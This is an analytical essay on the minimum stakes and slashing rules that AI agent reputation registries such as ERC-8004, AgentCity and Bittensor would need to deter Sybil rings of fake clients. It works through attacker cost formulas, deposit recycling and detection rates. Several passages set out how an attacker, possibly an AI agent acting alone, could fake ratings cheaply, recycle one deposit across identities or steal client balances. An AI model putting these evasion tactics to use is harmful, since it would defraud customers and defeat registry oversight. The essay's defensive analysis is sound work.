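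The benefit was also temporary for most sellers, who had to keep paying for fake reviews to sustain it. The rise in ratings disappeared within two to four weeks, and sales fell once sellers stopped recruiting. Real customers left more one-star reviews, and Amazon eventually deleted about 43 per cent of the products' reviews, typically after 53 days. Only the better position in search results remained two months after recruiting ended.

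New products with few reviews gained more than established ones. This differs from the eBay result, where the first dozen ratings made no detectable difference. This may be because Amazon's search results depend partly on ratings and sales, so a few reviews can make a product visible to customers who would otherwise never see it. The filter in an agent registry could have a similar effect.

### When the average payment is five cents

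Agents sell much cheaper things than postcards. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counts 11.64 million x402 payments on Base with a total value of $639,049, or about 5.5 cents each. If a good reputation raised that price by 8.1 per cent, as it did on eBay, the agent would gain less than half a cent per sale. It would need about 280 sales to gain the extra $1.23 that Swanson's reputation added to a single lot. The payments went to 84,314 sellers, who received an average of $7.58 each.

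A reputation can be valuable even if each job pays little, because an agent can do thousands of jobs in a day. The gain may also be more abrupt than on eBay. A person who distrusts a new eBay seller can still bid a little less, but a program with a minimum score won't deal with an agent below it at all, so crossing that threshold could take an agent from no income to all the income it can handle. A program can also read the full record before every purchase, which eBay's buyers apparently didn't do. That could expose a crude ring of fake identities or make a well-built one more convincing.

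Faking is also much cheaper for agents. The Amazon seller in the example spends $19.40 on each review, whereas an attacker who controls both wallets gets the payment back and spends only a fraction of a cent to record a rating on Base. Nobody deletes suspicious ERC-8004 ratings after 53 days, so the gain from a fake could last longer than it did on Amazon, at least until enough real customers add their own ratings.

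The closest 2026 figures for the value of an agent's reputation come from Xiong and colleagues, who added up x402 receipts on Base and found a median of $0.70 and a mean of $16.74 per paid agent. It is unknown how much of that income depended on scores. If faked ratings raised income by 8.1 per cent, the total gain would be about 6 cents for the median agent and $1.36 for an agent at the mean. If they doubled it, the gains would be $0.70 and $16.74. An attacker would presumably aim for work that pays well above the median.

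Even these sums may include money that principals paid themselves. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that such payments cost almost nothing to make, because the facilitator pays the gas. An agent that receives many payments may therefore have few real customers, and the average price of 5.5 cents may differ from what real customers pay.

Past income also excludes what an attacker could steal. Among the registered agents whose descriptions Xiong and colleagues could use, 67.1 per cent advertised trading or other financial services, although most of these had copied one of two templates. Such an agent might earn a few cents in fees while handling a client's entire balance, which an attacker with a faked reputation would try to steal.

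## What a stake costs an attacker

Suppose a registry requires a $50 stake from every identity. An attacker who runs 20 fake clients to gain an extra $500, as in the earlier example, must lock up $1,000. But unless someone proves misconduct, the attacker loses only what that money could have earned elsewhere.

That loss is small. Someone who could earn 5 per cent a year and instead locks up $100 for 30 days gives up:

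$100 × 0.05 × 30 / 365 = $0.41

If the locked asset earns 3 per cent, an attacker loses only the remaining 2 per cent, and the cost falls to $0.16. At the full 5 per cent, the attacker with 20 fake clients gives up $4.11 in a month, less than a hundredth of the gain.

### The cost of one identity

A stake costs more if the attacker might not get it back. The expected cost of one fake identity is:

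cost = S × (rT + p × s) + fees

An attacker who locks the minimum stake S for T years forgoes a return of S × r × T, where r is the attacker's yearly cost of capital. The expected loss from slashing is S × p × s, where p is the chance that the attacker is caught while the registry still holds the stake, and s is the share of the stake that the registry then slashes. The attacker also pays fees, which are mostly gas.

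The table applies the formula to a $50 stake with a 30-day lock, a 5 per cent cost of capital and slashing of one third. It leaves out fees.

| Chance of detection | Expected cost of one identity | Expected cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.21 | $4.11 |
| 1% | $0.37 | $7.44 |
| 10% | $1.87 | $37.44 |
| 50% | $8.54 | $170.78 |
| 80% | $13.54 | $270.78 |

Once the chance of detection passes about 1.2 per cent, the attacker can expect to lose more to confiscation than in forgone returns. But even at an 80 per cent chance of detection, the 20 identities cost less than the $500 they bring in. If the registry slashed the whole stake instead of a third, they would cost $804 at that same chance of detection.

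The cost of capital depends on what the registry accepts as a stake. Gatta and colleagues note that stablecoins are expensive to lock because their owner could lend them out, while an asset that has few other uses, or pays a return while locked, is cheap to lock. *Canonical LST* (2026) describes a staking design for the blockchain Tezos in which users hold tokens that represent staked money and gain value as it earns rewards. If a registry accepted such tokens, an attacker who wanted to own them anyway would give up almost nothing by staking them. A registry might still accept them to make staking cheaper for honest agents.

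A longer lock costs an attacker little in forgone returns, only $2.50 for a full year on a $50 stake. The lock is useful mainly because the stake can still be slashed until it ends. In *Canonical LST*, slashing takes the same percentage during the unbonding period as before it. But the lock has to last longer than the investigation. Amazon typically took 53 days to delete a bought review, so a 30-day lock would have ended too early.

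An attacker might also exit early by selling the identity along with its stake, because ERC-8004 identities are transferable. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed extension of the standard, makes identities non-transferable so that a buyer can't inherit a reputation someone else earned. That would make such sales harder, but a seller could still hand over the wallet's key.

The share s should count only money that the attacker can't recover. If a registry pays half of every slashed stake to whoever reports the misconduct, an attacker who expects exposure can report the identity from another wallet and get half the money back. A registry can limit this by burning part of the slashed stake, as *BE-CTDE* (2026) does in its design for groups of agents that learn together.

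Repeated penalties can also shrink. If a registry slashes a third of the remaining stake each time, a $50 stake loses $16.67 the first time and $11.11 the second. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) proposes countering this by raising the penalty rate for operators with suspicious records. A registry with a minimum stake can instead require the holder to top up the stake or leave.

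An attacker's loss on a whole ring depends on how many of its identities the registry can link. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025) proposes that splitting a stake among identities that behave identically should not change the total amount slashed. A registry can apply that principle only to identities it can link. If it proves misconduct by only one of the 20 fake clients, the attacker loses at most $50 of the $1,000.

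### The AgentCity multiplier

When most of the cost comes from slashing, the formula gives a simple rule for the size of the stake. Let G be the profit from cheating, and ignore fees and the forgone return. Cheating doesn't pay if p × s × S is greater than G, so the stake must satisfy:

S > G / (p × s)

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, April 2026), a design for an economy of agents with accountable human owners, puts numbers into this rule. It estimates the chance of detection at 0.805 and sets the slashed share at 0.33, so the stake must be about 3.8 times the profit. An agent that could steal $100,000 through one job would need a stake of $376,259. The paper calculates that locking that sum for a day would cost an honest agent about $52, at 5 per cent a year, while a cheat would expect to lose $100,000 through slashing.

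This stake is a task bond for a single job. AgentCity also has a registration stake for each identity, but the pseudocode for the registration contract includes no way to slash it and returns all of it when the agent leaves. The multiplier would apply to an identity stake only if the registry could slash that stake and were about as likely to detect the offence.

The 0.805 comes from a system in which three agents do the same task and the system accepts a result if two of them agree. Ruan and Zhang consider a result that has the right format but the wrong meaning. They assume that each honest agent has a 50 per cent chance of noticing and that one agent noticing is enough, provided that honest agents are in the majority. The chance of detection is then:

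- 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 if all three agents are honest
- 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 if one of them colludes
- 0 if two or three collude, because they win the vote.

Ruan and Zhang weight these cases by assuming that each agent has a 12 per cent chance of being willing to collude. All three agents are then honest 68.1 per cent of the time, and exactly one colludes 27.9 per cent of the time. The average is 0.681 × 0.875 + 0.279 × 0.75, or 0.805.

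The 12 per cent rests on the assumptions that 90 per cent of agents would collude in an open system without stakes, and that this share falls exponentially as the registration stake rises. The stake in this calculation is worth about $2.50, and a refundable deposit that small seems unlikely to reduce the share of willing colluders from 90 to 12 per cent. Ruan and Zhang also keep the 12 per cent when they raise the registration stake to a tenth of the job's value, although at $10,000 their own formula would put the share at practically zero.

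Ruan and Zhang report how the multiplier changes with the inputs. If each honest agent notices a bad result only a third of the time, the multiplier rises from 3.8 to 4.8. If all three agents use the same language model and therefore make the same mistakes, detection falls to 0.48 and the multiplier rises to 6.3. Using five agents instead of three lowers the multiplier to 3.2. For real deployments, they recommend tripling the calculated stake to allow for errors in these estimates.

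The paper describes the 90 per cent detection figure and the rate at which it falls as assumed values, to be calibrated later. No experiment had tested the detection figure when the paper was published. The main experiments were still running, and a pilot with five agents had checked only whether the simulation was workable.

The calculation also assumes that each agent decides independently whether to collude, which is not true in a Sybil attack. Suppose the system picks the three agents at random from a large pool and one principal controls half of it. That principal gets at least two of the three places half the time. With the other assumptions unchanged, detection falls to 0.39 and the multiplier rises to 7.8. An attacker who adds identities must therefore put up more in stakes but is less likely to be slashed.

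The multiplier depends too on whether a cheat keeps the profit after detection. AgentCity assumes that it does. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for recording claims in supply chains, assumes that detection reverses the gain, so the cheat profits only with probability 1 − p. The rule then becomes:

S > G × (1 − p) / (p × s)

With AgentCity's numbers, the stake need only be about 0.73 times the profit. Which version applies to a faked reputation depends on when the registry exposes the ring. If it does so before any customers arrive, it can erase the score, and the attacker makes no profit. If the agent has already taken customers' money, it may keep that money and lose only the stake.

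### Who decides that a job was fake

AgentCity's 0.805 is the chance that someone notices a bad result, but a synthetic job can produce a good result. If a fake client pays the favoured agent for a translation and receives a correct one, both sides report satisfaction and nobody opens a dispute. The job is fake only because the same principal owns both the client and the agent, and that principal has no reason to reveal it.

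Blockchains usually reserve slashing for offences that are much easier to prove. On Ethereum, participants called validators stake money for the right to propose and vote on new blocks of transactions. A validator may propose only one block in each 12-second slot. If it signs two different blocks for the same slot, the signatures prove the offence, and any computer can check them without witnesses. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) describes the standard such rules aim for, a cryptographic proof that identifies the violators with only a negligible chance of identifying an honest validator.

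Detection is also fast. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counts 248 slashings up to 15 May 2023, about 81 per cent of them within ten slots (two minutes) of the offence. Nobody can produce a similar proof that two wallets have the same owner, and a suspicious pattern may take months to appear.

*Proof of Useful Attestation* (2026), a design for a blockchain that records signed statements, lists both kinds of offence. If a validator includes a statement with an invalid signature, any honest validator can detect it during the vote. If a validator inflates its own reputation by trading statements with accounts it controls, the design relies on rules of thumb about how the addresses are connected, which it leaves to an unwritten appendix. This second offence carries the highest penalty on the list, although the proof of it would be the weakest.

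Even a dispute over quality can be hard to settle. In AGNT2, Ruan and Zhang rule out re-running a language model's job as proof that its answer was wrong, because the same model can answer the same request differently. They leave such cases to a future arbitration system. AgentBond, described in Ethereum's discussion thread on ERC-8004, sends disputes to three reviewers, who see the request, the agent's script and the result, and decide by majority. But the review begins only when the client and the agent disagree. A principal can also create completed jobs and payments on the blockchain by hiring its own agent, although AgentBond's developers argue that nobody can fake a score based on these records.

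A registry could instead pay insiders to come forward. *STAKE* (2026), a protocol against spending the same money twice, gives participants who betray a colluding group the slashed stakes of the other members. This might work against an operator who hires outsiders to leave ratings, as the Amazon sellers did, but it can't work when one principal controls every identity, because no one else is in the group to betray it.

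If p, the probability of confiscation, is zero, the expected confiscation is zero however large the stake is. Ruan and Zhang say no finite stake is enough against attacks that AgentCity can't detect. The attacker's only costs are then the forgone return on the stake and the fees. The same is true for an attacker who controls the ledger and can stop it from carrying out a penalty.

### Slashing the wrong agent

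A registry can raise p by accepting weaker evidence, but it will then slash more honest agents. If it slashed everyone flagged by Xiong and colleagues' shared-funder test, it might confiscate the stakes of thousands of people who had just withdrawn money from the same exchange.

Slashing honest agents by mistake also weakens deterrence. *BE-CTDE* compares the chance of slashing for an agent that cheats with the chance for one that doesn't, and only the difference discourages cheating. Suppose a test catches 30 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest agents, and the registry takes the full $50. A cheating agent then expects to lose $15 and an honest one $5, so cheating adds only $10 to an agent's expected loss. The full $15 still deters an attacker from creating a fake identity that would otherwise not exist. But the $5 an honest agent expects to lose is about 24 times what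 it gives up by locking the money for a month.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of services that promise to include a transaction in a coming block, notes that a provider can lose its stake by accident if a server or network connection fails. A party with the power to slash can also use it against someone who did nothing wrong. *STAKESURE* (2024) limits its analysis mainly to offences such as double-signing, partly because no protocol can reliably establish who is to blame when the system stops making progress.

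Accusers may lie to make money or to hurt a competitor. A translation client who receives good work could call it worthless and try to collect the agent's $40 bond as compensation. A competitor could frame an agent by giving it top ratings from twenty new wallets and then reporting it for running a Sybil ring. The ratings would be fake, but the accused agent wouldn't have posted them.

One remedy is to make accusers stake money too, as in AgentChain's disputes over computations, where the winner collects both deposits. An accuser who correctly suspects a Sybil ring but can't prove common ownership would lose the deposit, though, so the rule could discourage honest reports.

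*TAP* lets an appointed party lower an agent's score by anything from 0.01% to 100% of the scale, instead of confiscating capital. A mistake therefore costs the agent no capital, but the penalty stays on its record even after it disconnects the account involved. An attacker can abandon a fake identity with a ruined score, while an honest agent would lose its whole history by doing so.

### One deposit, twelve identities

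An attacker with K fake identities has to lock K times the stake S only if all of them need a stake at the same time. ERC-8004 keeps a rating on record after its author stops using the registry. If a registry kept this rule and required a $50 stake for 30 days, an attacker could register one identity, give the agent it wants to promote a good rating, then withdraw the $50 and use it for the next identity. In a year, the agent could get good ratings from twelve apparently independent clients without the attacker ever having more than $50 locked.

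Recycling reduces the capital the attacker needs at any one time from $600 to $50, though the forgone return is still $0.21 per identity, or $2.47 for all twelve. Needing less capital helps most when the attacker's budget is small, as it might be for an AI agent acting alone. Recycling also limits the attacker's loss from late detection. If the registry discovers the ring in the twelfth month, it can slash only one $50 stake, because the attacker has already withdrawn the money from the other eleven identities.

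Deleting the departing identity's own score, as AgentCity does, wouldn't help, because the attacker wants the ratings that the identity gave to others.

The fix is to count a rating only while its author's stake remains in place. To keep twelve fake ratings active, the attacker must then keep $600 locked, which costs $30 a year in forgone returns at 5 per cent, so the cost rises with the time the attacker benefits from the score. But if the agent is meant to steal a client's money within a month, the forgone return is still only $2.47, and the fix makes the attack harder only because the attacker needs all $600 at once.

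Erasing customers' ratings when they leave also removes honest ones. Rated agents on Base have an average of 4.3 ratings, so one customer's departure could erase about a quarter of a typical agent's record. If a customer leaves after a bad experience, their warning disappears, so the agent at fault could pay them to go. A satisfied customer could demand money to stay.

*TAP* counts an agent's good reputation on another blockchain only while the agent keeps its account there linked, but it keeps penalties even after the agent removes the link. A registry could treat ratings the same way, letting praise expire when its author withdraws the deposit but keeping complaints. That would preserve honest customers' warnings, but an attacker could then reuse one deposit to leave twelve permanent complaints a year against a competitor.

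Under either version, a customer who buys once must leave the stake in place for as long as they want their positive rating to count. At 5 per cent a year, a $50 stake costs that customer $2.50 annually, for a purchase that may have cost five cents.

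## Setting the minimum stake

Ruan and Zhang want AGNT2's minimum stake to exceed the reputation yield of one faked interaction. The following illustrative example tests that rule.

An attacker runs 20 fake clients. Each hires the attacker's favoured agent five times, for 100 hires in total, which raises the agent's score and brings in an extra $500 from real customers. Each stake stays locked for 90 days, and the attacker could otherwise earn 5 per cent a year on that money. The calculation leaves out the favoured agent's own stake, which it would need even without the fakes.

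### The AGNT2 rule taken literally

A gain of $500 from 100 interactions is $5 per interaction, so the rule calls for a minimum stake just above $5. The 20 fake clients then lock about $100, and the attacker gives up:

$100 × 0.05 × 90 / 365 = $1.23

The attacker spends $1.23 to gain $500.

The rule would work if the attacker lost the stake for good and each identity earned credit for only one interaction. Every fake would then cost more than $5 and bring in $5. But here each fake supplies five interactions, so it brings in $25. The attacker also gets the stake back, so every dollar locked for 90 days costs only 1.23 cents. The stake would have to be five times higher to correct for the extra interactions and another 81 times higher to correct for the refund:

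$5 × 5 × 81.1 = $2,028

On ERC-8004, the gap between identities and interactions is often much wider. The average reviewer has submitted 4.9 ratings on Ethereum, 40 on Base and 387 on BNB Smart Chain, according to Xiong and colleagues. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), updated with data to 1 September 2026, counts 505,567 feedback submissions and warns that a few dozen addresses control the supply of it. It recommends a stake or bond for each registration, but that alone wouldn't limit how much feedback each address can submit.

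The attacker can also lower the minimum stake by faking more interactions. If the 20 clients hire the agent 10,000 times and the gain is still $500, the yield falls to 5 cents per interaction. The rule then requires a stake of just over 5 cents, and the whole ring locks about $1.

On a more generous reading, nearly all the value could come from the first job with each new client, because Ruan and Zhang want the score to depend mainly on the number of distinct counterparties. That job would yield close to $25. Twenty stakes of $25 would lock $500, as much as the attack brings in, but the attacker would still give up only $6.16.

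### The break-even condition

Xiong and colleagues give a better standard: manipulating a score should cost more than the attacker can extract from the manipulation. Let G(K) be the total gain from K fake identities, and let c be the expected cost of one. The attack doesn't pay if, for every K:

K × c > G(K)

Dividing by K gives c > G(K) / K, so each fake must cost more than the average gain per fake. The attacker chooses the size of the ring, which means that the registry has to use the highest average for any K. The expected cost of one identity, leaving out fees, is S × (rT + p × s), where p is the chance of detection and s is the share of the stake that the registry slashes. The minimum stake must therefore satisfy:

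S > [highest value of G(K) / K] / (rT + p × s)

The most profitable ring size depends on how clients use the score. For example, if they hire only agents with at least 20 distinct counterparties, 10 fakes earn nothing, 20 earn $25 each, and 40 earn $12.50 each. The registry should therefore base the minimum stake on a ring of 20.

If an agent's score is the plain mean of its ratings, the profit per fake can be highest with a single fake. For the earlier agent with ten ratings averaging 80, where a point was worth $5, one top rating brings in about $9, while two bring in an average of $8.33 each. However, a ring of 21 agents that all promote one another might gain up to $500 per identity.

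If an attacker gains $25 from each of 20 fake identities, the minimum stake depends on what happens after the attacker locks it. If the registry never slashes anyone, rT is about 0.0123 and the minimum stake is $25 / rT, or about $2,028 per identity. The attacker then has to lock $40,556 in total to gain $500.

Suppose the registry catches half the fakes before they can withdraw and slashes half the stake of each one it catches. An attacker can expect to lose 25 per cent of the total staked to slashing, plus the 1.23 per cent in forgone returns. The minimum stake falls to $25 / 0.2623, or about $95.

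Detection may also cancel the gain. If the registry has a 50 per cent chance of exposing the whole group before any customers arrive, the expected gain is $250, or $12.50 per fake. With the same slashing, the minimum stake is about $48.

AGNT2 would freeze a suspicious agent's reputation, but Ruan and Zhang don't describe slashing the ring's stakes. A freeze that works half the time would also halve the expected gain, but the stake would still have to be $1,014.

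| | Minimum stake | Locked by 20 fakes | Attacker's expected gain | Attacker's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNT2 rule, taken literally | $5 | $100 | $500 | $1.23 |
| Locking alone | $2,028 | $40,556 | $500 | $500 |
| Half caught, half of stake slashed | $95 | $1,906 | $500 | $500 |
| Same, and detection cancels the gain | $48 | $953 | $250 | $250 |
| Detection cancels the gain, no slashing | $1,014 | $20,278 | $250 | $250 |

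The lower figures depend on a detection rate that the registry has to guess. If it sets the stake at $95 because it expects to catch half the fakes but catches only one in ten, the attacker's expected cost falls to about $119. If those few detections don't reduce the $500 gain, the attack is very profitable.

The minimum stake also depends on whether the registry can link one fake to the others. Suppose each fake has an independent 5 per cent chance of detection, and the registry slashes half the stake of every fake it identifies. If it can punish only the ones it catches, the minimum stake is about $670. If one catch exposes all 20 and cancels the gain, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, and a stake of $27 is enough. A registry that can prove accounts share an owner may therefore be able to lower its minimum much further by doing so than by slashing more of each stake.

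### Applying the condition to ERC-8004

The same method gives a rough figure for ERC-8004. On Base, one top rating can lift the median rated agent past a score of 90, and Xiong and colleagues found that agents with recorded payments had received a median of $0.70 and a mean of $16.74. If every reviewer had to lock a stake for 30 days, with capital costing 5 per cent a year and no slashing, each dollar locked would cost 0.41 cents. The stake would have to be about $170 for one rating to cost as much as the median agent had received, and about $4,070 for it to cost as much as the mean.

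Both figures are based on counting an agent's total earnings as the gain from one fake rating, which is probably far too high an estimate. If a better score raised income by only 8.1 per cent, the premium buyers paid in the eBay experiment, the required stakes would be about $14 and $330.

Other simplifications make the figures too low. Past payments don't include what an agent could steal from a client. The calculation also assumes that a reviewer rates only one agent, but the average reviewer on Base has rated 9.3. If one identity could promote nine agents with median incomes, the stake would have to be about $1,530. An attacker would also choose to promote profitable agents over typical ones, so even a minimum based on the mean could be too low for those agents.

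The time periods also don't match. The payments accumulated over as much as 14 weeks, while the stake stays locked for 30 days. The rating could keep bringing in money after that.

Slashing would change the result more than any of these corrections. If the registry caught half the fake reviewers and took half of each stake, the minimum would fall from $170 to $2.75 for the median and from $4,070 to $66 for the mean. The estimates range from a few dollars to thousands, so the existing data aren't enough for a registry to choose a minimum.

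### A fixed minimum

The simplest approach is to require the same minimum stake from every identity. The Graph, a network that organises blockchain data and answers queries about it, does this for indexers, the operators who run its computers. According to its *Glossary*, each indexer must stake at least 100,000 GRT, the network's token. If someone successfully disputes an indexer's data, the indexer loses 2.5 per cent of its own stake. Half goes to the person who raised the dispute, and the network burns the other half.

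An indexer with the minimum stake would therefore lose 2,500 GRT. A recent upgrade lets arbitrators take up to 10 per cent, but The Graph still recommends 2.5 per cent. Figment, a company that stakes tokens for customers, says the waiting period for withdrawals is about 28 days.

A large stake deters much less when only a small part of it can be lost. If the illustrative registry caught half the fakes but slashed only 2.5 per cent of each stake, its minimum would have to be about $1,007 instead of $95. The Graph has a reason to be lenient, because an indexer can serve wrong data by accident. Running 20 fake clients is hardly ever an accident, so a registry that could prove it would have less reason to be lenient.

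A registry that sets a fixed minimum also has to specify whose money counts. On Polkadot, a blockchain, other token holders can back a validator with their own stakes. In one period in November 2024, the least-backed validator had about 1.16 million DOT, Polkadot's token, behind it. Since March 2026, Polkadot has also required each validator to stake at least 10,000 DOT of its own, which the network can slash. On The Graph, others can delegate to an indexer up to 16 times its own stake, but the minimum and the penalty apply only to the indexer's own money. An agent registry that counted delegated stakes towards the minimum would let an attacker risk other people's money.

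Olas, a network with its own agent registry, requires operators to post a bond for each agent instance, a running copy of an agent. The bond must be in the token chosen when the creator minted the agent, so the dollar values of two bonds in the same registry can change independently. Olas' *Manage the life cycle of a service* lists a final stage called "Terminated Bonded", which comes after the agent has stopped running.

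### A share of the value at stake

A fixed stake that deters an attacker from faking a record for five-cent jobs may be too small to deter one for jobs worth $100,000. AgentCity therefore scales the stake with the value of a mission, a project that several agents carry out together. For real deployments, Ruan and Zhang propose a registration stake of 10 per cent of that value as a rule of thumb.

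For a $100,000 mission, each identity would lock $10,000. Ruan and Zhang estimate that a Sybil attack with ten agents would cost about $100,000, the full value of the mission, compared with about $25 in the prototype, where each stake is worth $2.50.

An attacker who gets the stakes back loses much less than the amount locked. At 5 per cent a year, locking $100,000 for 90 days costs $1,233. If ten fakes could capture an entire $100,000 mission, each would have to cost the attacker $10,000 to offset the gain. If locking were the only cost, that would require a stake of about $811,000 per identity, more than eight times the mission's value. If the registry caught half the fakes and slashed half the stake of each one it caught, the required stake would be about $38,000, or 38 per cent of the mission's value. A stake of 10 per cent of the mission's value is enough only if the attacker is sure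 to lose all ten stakes completely, and AgentCity's published registration contract can't slash stakes at all.

Ruan and Zhang also combine the costs of an attack in one formula, which adds the registration stakes, the bonds for individual tasks and the cost of running the agents. In their example, five fake agents bidding on ten tasks must put up about $16.25 in stakes and bonds. The attacker can recover the stakes and bonds, but not the money spent on computing. Locking up the stakes and bonds for 90 days would cost an attacker who was never caught about 20 cents.

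The number ten is also arbitrary. AgentCity's system for checking results accepts an answer when two of three agents agree, so an attacker who got two agents assigned to the same check would need to lock only $20,000 in registration stakes. An agent also registers once but may take part in many missions. If it registered for a $1,000 mission with a stake of $100 and later joined one worth $100,000, the registry would have to require another $9,900 or accept a stake that was far too small.

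Gatta and colleagues tie the stake to all the business that clients entrust to an agent. If the registry always slashes the full stake and the thief can start again for free, a theft brings in no more than one period of honest work when the stake, as a share of the business, is at least:

(θ − f) / (1 − a)

As before, θ is the share an agent can steal and f is its honest fee, while a is the cost of locking one dollar for the period. This cost raises the required stake because honest agents pay it and thieves don't. If locking money costs nothing, Gatta and colleagues' values of 0.7 for θ and 0.06 for f require a stake of $64 for every $100 of business. At AgentCity's estimated rates of detection and slashing, the stake would have to be about $241.

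This formula compares income in only one period. An agent that stays honest also protects its later income, so a smaller stake might be enough in practice. More importantly, the formula is designed to stop an agent from stealing, and a fake client in a Sybil ring may never handle customers' money. A registry that set each stake by the amount of customer business an identity handles would require almost no stake from the fake clients.

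Counting every payment would prevent that. The Graph has a rule like this on top of its fixed minimum. For example, an indexer that collects 10 GRT in fees might have to lock 50 GRT of its stake for a time. If an agent registry did the same, fake payments would also tie up capital, but an attacker could reuse that capital after each release, as with a task bond.

### A price set by demand

Bittensor lets demand set the price of joining instead of fixing it in advance. The network consists of separate markets called subnets, where miners provide services such as computing power or trading signals and validators score their work. Miners pay to join a subnet. According to Bittensor's *Registration burn*, each registration raises the price by 26 per cent, and the price then halves every 360 blocks (batches of transactions) by default. The default price limits are 0.0005 and 100 TAO, the network's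 token. The subnet burns the full payment unless its owner chooses otherwise.

The price is meant to settle at what a place is worth. A miner who expects to earn $25 from joining will pay up to $25, so nobody has to estimate that value. This works best when many people want to join at once. In a subnet that few people want to join, the price stays at the minimum, however valuable a fake identity might be to an attacker.

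An attacker can also keep the price low by waiting between registrations. Suppose an attacker wants 20 identities in a subnet where the price is at its default minimum. Registering them in quick succession costs 0.194 TAO in total, because each costs 26 per cent more than the last. If the attacker waits 120 blocks between registrations, the price falls back to the minimum every time, and all 20 cost 0.01 TAO in total. At $313 per TAO, roughly the price in June 2026, the totals are about $61 and $3. The rising price therefore slows an attacker down without making the attack much more expensive for one who starts early.

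Creating a subnet is much more expensive. Miller (2026) reported in *Bittensor's Subnet Registration Costs Soar to $470,000* that the price had risen from 230 to 1,500 TAO. The price doubles with every new subnet and then declines slowly. Owners used to get this payment back, but according to TAO Daily's *Bittensor’s Mainnet Upgrade*, Bittensor began burning it in October 2025.

The table compares the minimum for joining each system.

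| System | Who pays | Minimum | Locked or burned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Graph | Each indexer | 100,000 GRT | Locked |
| Polkadot | Each validator | 10,000 DOT of its own | Locked |
| Olas | The operator of each agent instance | A bond in the agent's chosen token | Locked |
| Bittensor | Each miner joining a subnet | 0.0005 TAO by default, more when demand is high | Burned by default |
| ERC-8004 | Each agent | None, apart from gas | Neither |

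### Deposits that miners earn back

A burned fee does nothing to discourage misconduct after registration, because the miner has nothing left to lose. Bittensor's *Registration collateral* describes an optional remedy in which a subnet locks up to 95 per cent of the entry price instead of burning it, and the miner gets the locked money back only by earning rewards. If validators stop scoring a miner they suspect of cheating, its rewards stop and the rest of its deposit stays locked indefinitely.

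This could make a minimum stake much more effective, because a fake that never earns loses its deposit without anyone having to prove misconduct. In the illustrative example, a minimum just above $25 would then be enough, provided the fakes had no way to earn their deposits back. On Bittensor, the network pays rewards according to the validators' scores, but in a registry that counted any payment as earnings, the 20 fakes could hire one another until they had recovered their deposits.

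In an example from Bittensor's guide, a subnet pays for trading signals, and one miner uses a strategy that looks excellent for months before it collapses. By then the miner has collected 80 TAO in rewards. If the entry price is 10 TAO and the subnet burns it, the miner is still 70 TAO ahead and can start again under a new name.

The guide suggests burning 1 TAO, locking the other 9, and releasing 0.2 TAO for every TAO earned. It correctly says that the miner must then earn about 8.3 TAO to break even, but burning all 10 TAO would raise that to 10. The deposit is also fully released once the miner has earned 45 TAO. A miner who earns 80 TAO therefore gets all 9 back and comes out 79 ahead, compared with 70 under a full burn. These sums assume that the subnet's own token, in which the network pays rewards and holds deposits, keeps its value in TAO.

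At the same entry price, a deposit that miners can partly recover can't deter them more than a nonrefundable fee. But honest miners may accept a higher price if they expect to recover most of it. At an entry price of 100 TAO, with 10 burned and 90 locked, the cheating miner would earn 80, recover 16 and end up 4 TAO short. An honest miner who stayed long enough to recover the locked 90 would pay only the 10 TAO burned.

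Bittensor also describes a marketplace for computing power that scales the deposit with the size of the business. A miner who offers four machines must lock 25 units of the subnet's token for each, or 100 in total. A machine that earns about one unit per scoring round takes about 25 rounds to earn back its deposit. The marketplace can choose this period to match a typical rental, so a miner who wants to leave has a reason to finish the job.

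### Why the right number changes

Even a well-chosen minimum can become too low if it is set in a token whose price falls. The Graph, Polkadot and Bittensor all set theirs in tokens. Suppose the illustrative registry converts its $95 minimum into a token that then loses half its value. The expected cost of the same stakes falls to $250, but the attack still brings in $500. In Ruan and Zhang's example, AgentCity's $10,000 registration stake is 4 ether. If the price of ether fell by half, the stake would be worth 5 per cent of the mission's value instead of 10 per cent.

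Bittensor's guide describes one benefit of having miners hold their deposits in the token of the subnet they work for. An attack that damages the subnet also reduces the value of the attacker's deposit. But this deters an attacker only if traders notice the damage, and an attacker could offset the loss by betting against the token. A registry could instead set its minimum in dollars and accept stablecoins, although locking these up is expensive for honest agents.

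The minimum also has to change with the value of the work. If agents in the illustrative market start handling larger jobs and the gain rises from $500 to $5,000, the minimum with slashing has to rise from $95 to $953. The registry must then decide whether the new minimum applies to existing identities. Bittensor applies changes in its registration deposit only to new registrations, so that a subnet's owner can't suddenly lock more of a miner's money. If an agent registry followed that rule, an attacker could register 20 fakes at the old minimum while jobs were small, let them build up years of uneventful history, and use them once jobs became valuable.

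Bittensor's computing marketplace has a way around this, because its validators check how much each miner currently has locked. When the requirement rises, a miner can direct future rewards into the deposit until it reaches the new level. But validators may refuse to score the miner until then, and a miner without a score earns no rewards. Some miners would therefore have to top up the deposit with their own money immediately.

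Changes outside the registry are the hardest to track. Anyone can read an ERC-8004 score and risk any amount on it. Other services may also reuse the agents' identities or score them differently. Xiong and colleagues found 605 ERC-8004 identities on Base that Olas had linked to services in its own registry. Another service, Helixa, calculates its own score for agents on Base instead of using the registry's mean. Operators who set the minimum stake using their registry's formula don't know what a fake history is worth under Helixa's.

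If the same 20 fake clients bring in $500 in each of three markets, the gain per fake is $75, and the minimum stake with slashing rises from $95 to $286. A registry that sees payments in only one market would still choose $95. This problem may be limited for now, because Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the scores of the same agents on different blockchains, which suggests that reputations don't yet carry over well. But the registry couldn't reliably tell when that changed.

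A registry could at least publish the largest gain its minimum stake is meant to deter, so that clients with more at risk would know to demand a task bond or other evidence. Ruan and Zhang do this for AgentCity's prototype, calculating that its smallest task bond deters cheating only when the expected profit is below about ten cents.

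## What a minimum stake costs honest agents

Honest agents have to lock the same minimum stake as attackers, and usually for longer. An attacker can withdraw once the fraud has paid off, but an honest agent has to keep its money locked for as long as it works. The earlier minimum of about $95 ($95.30 before rounding) assumes that the registry catches half the fakes and slashes half the stake of each. At an annual return of 5 per cent, an honest agent with that stake forgoes $4.77 a year, while an attacker who leaves after 90 days forgoes $1.17 in total.

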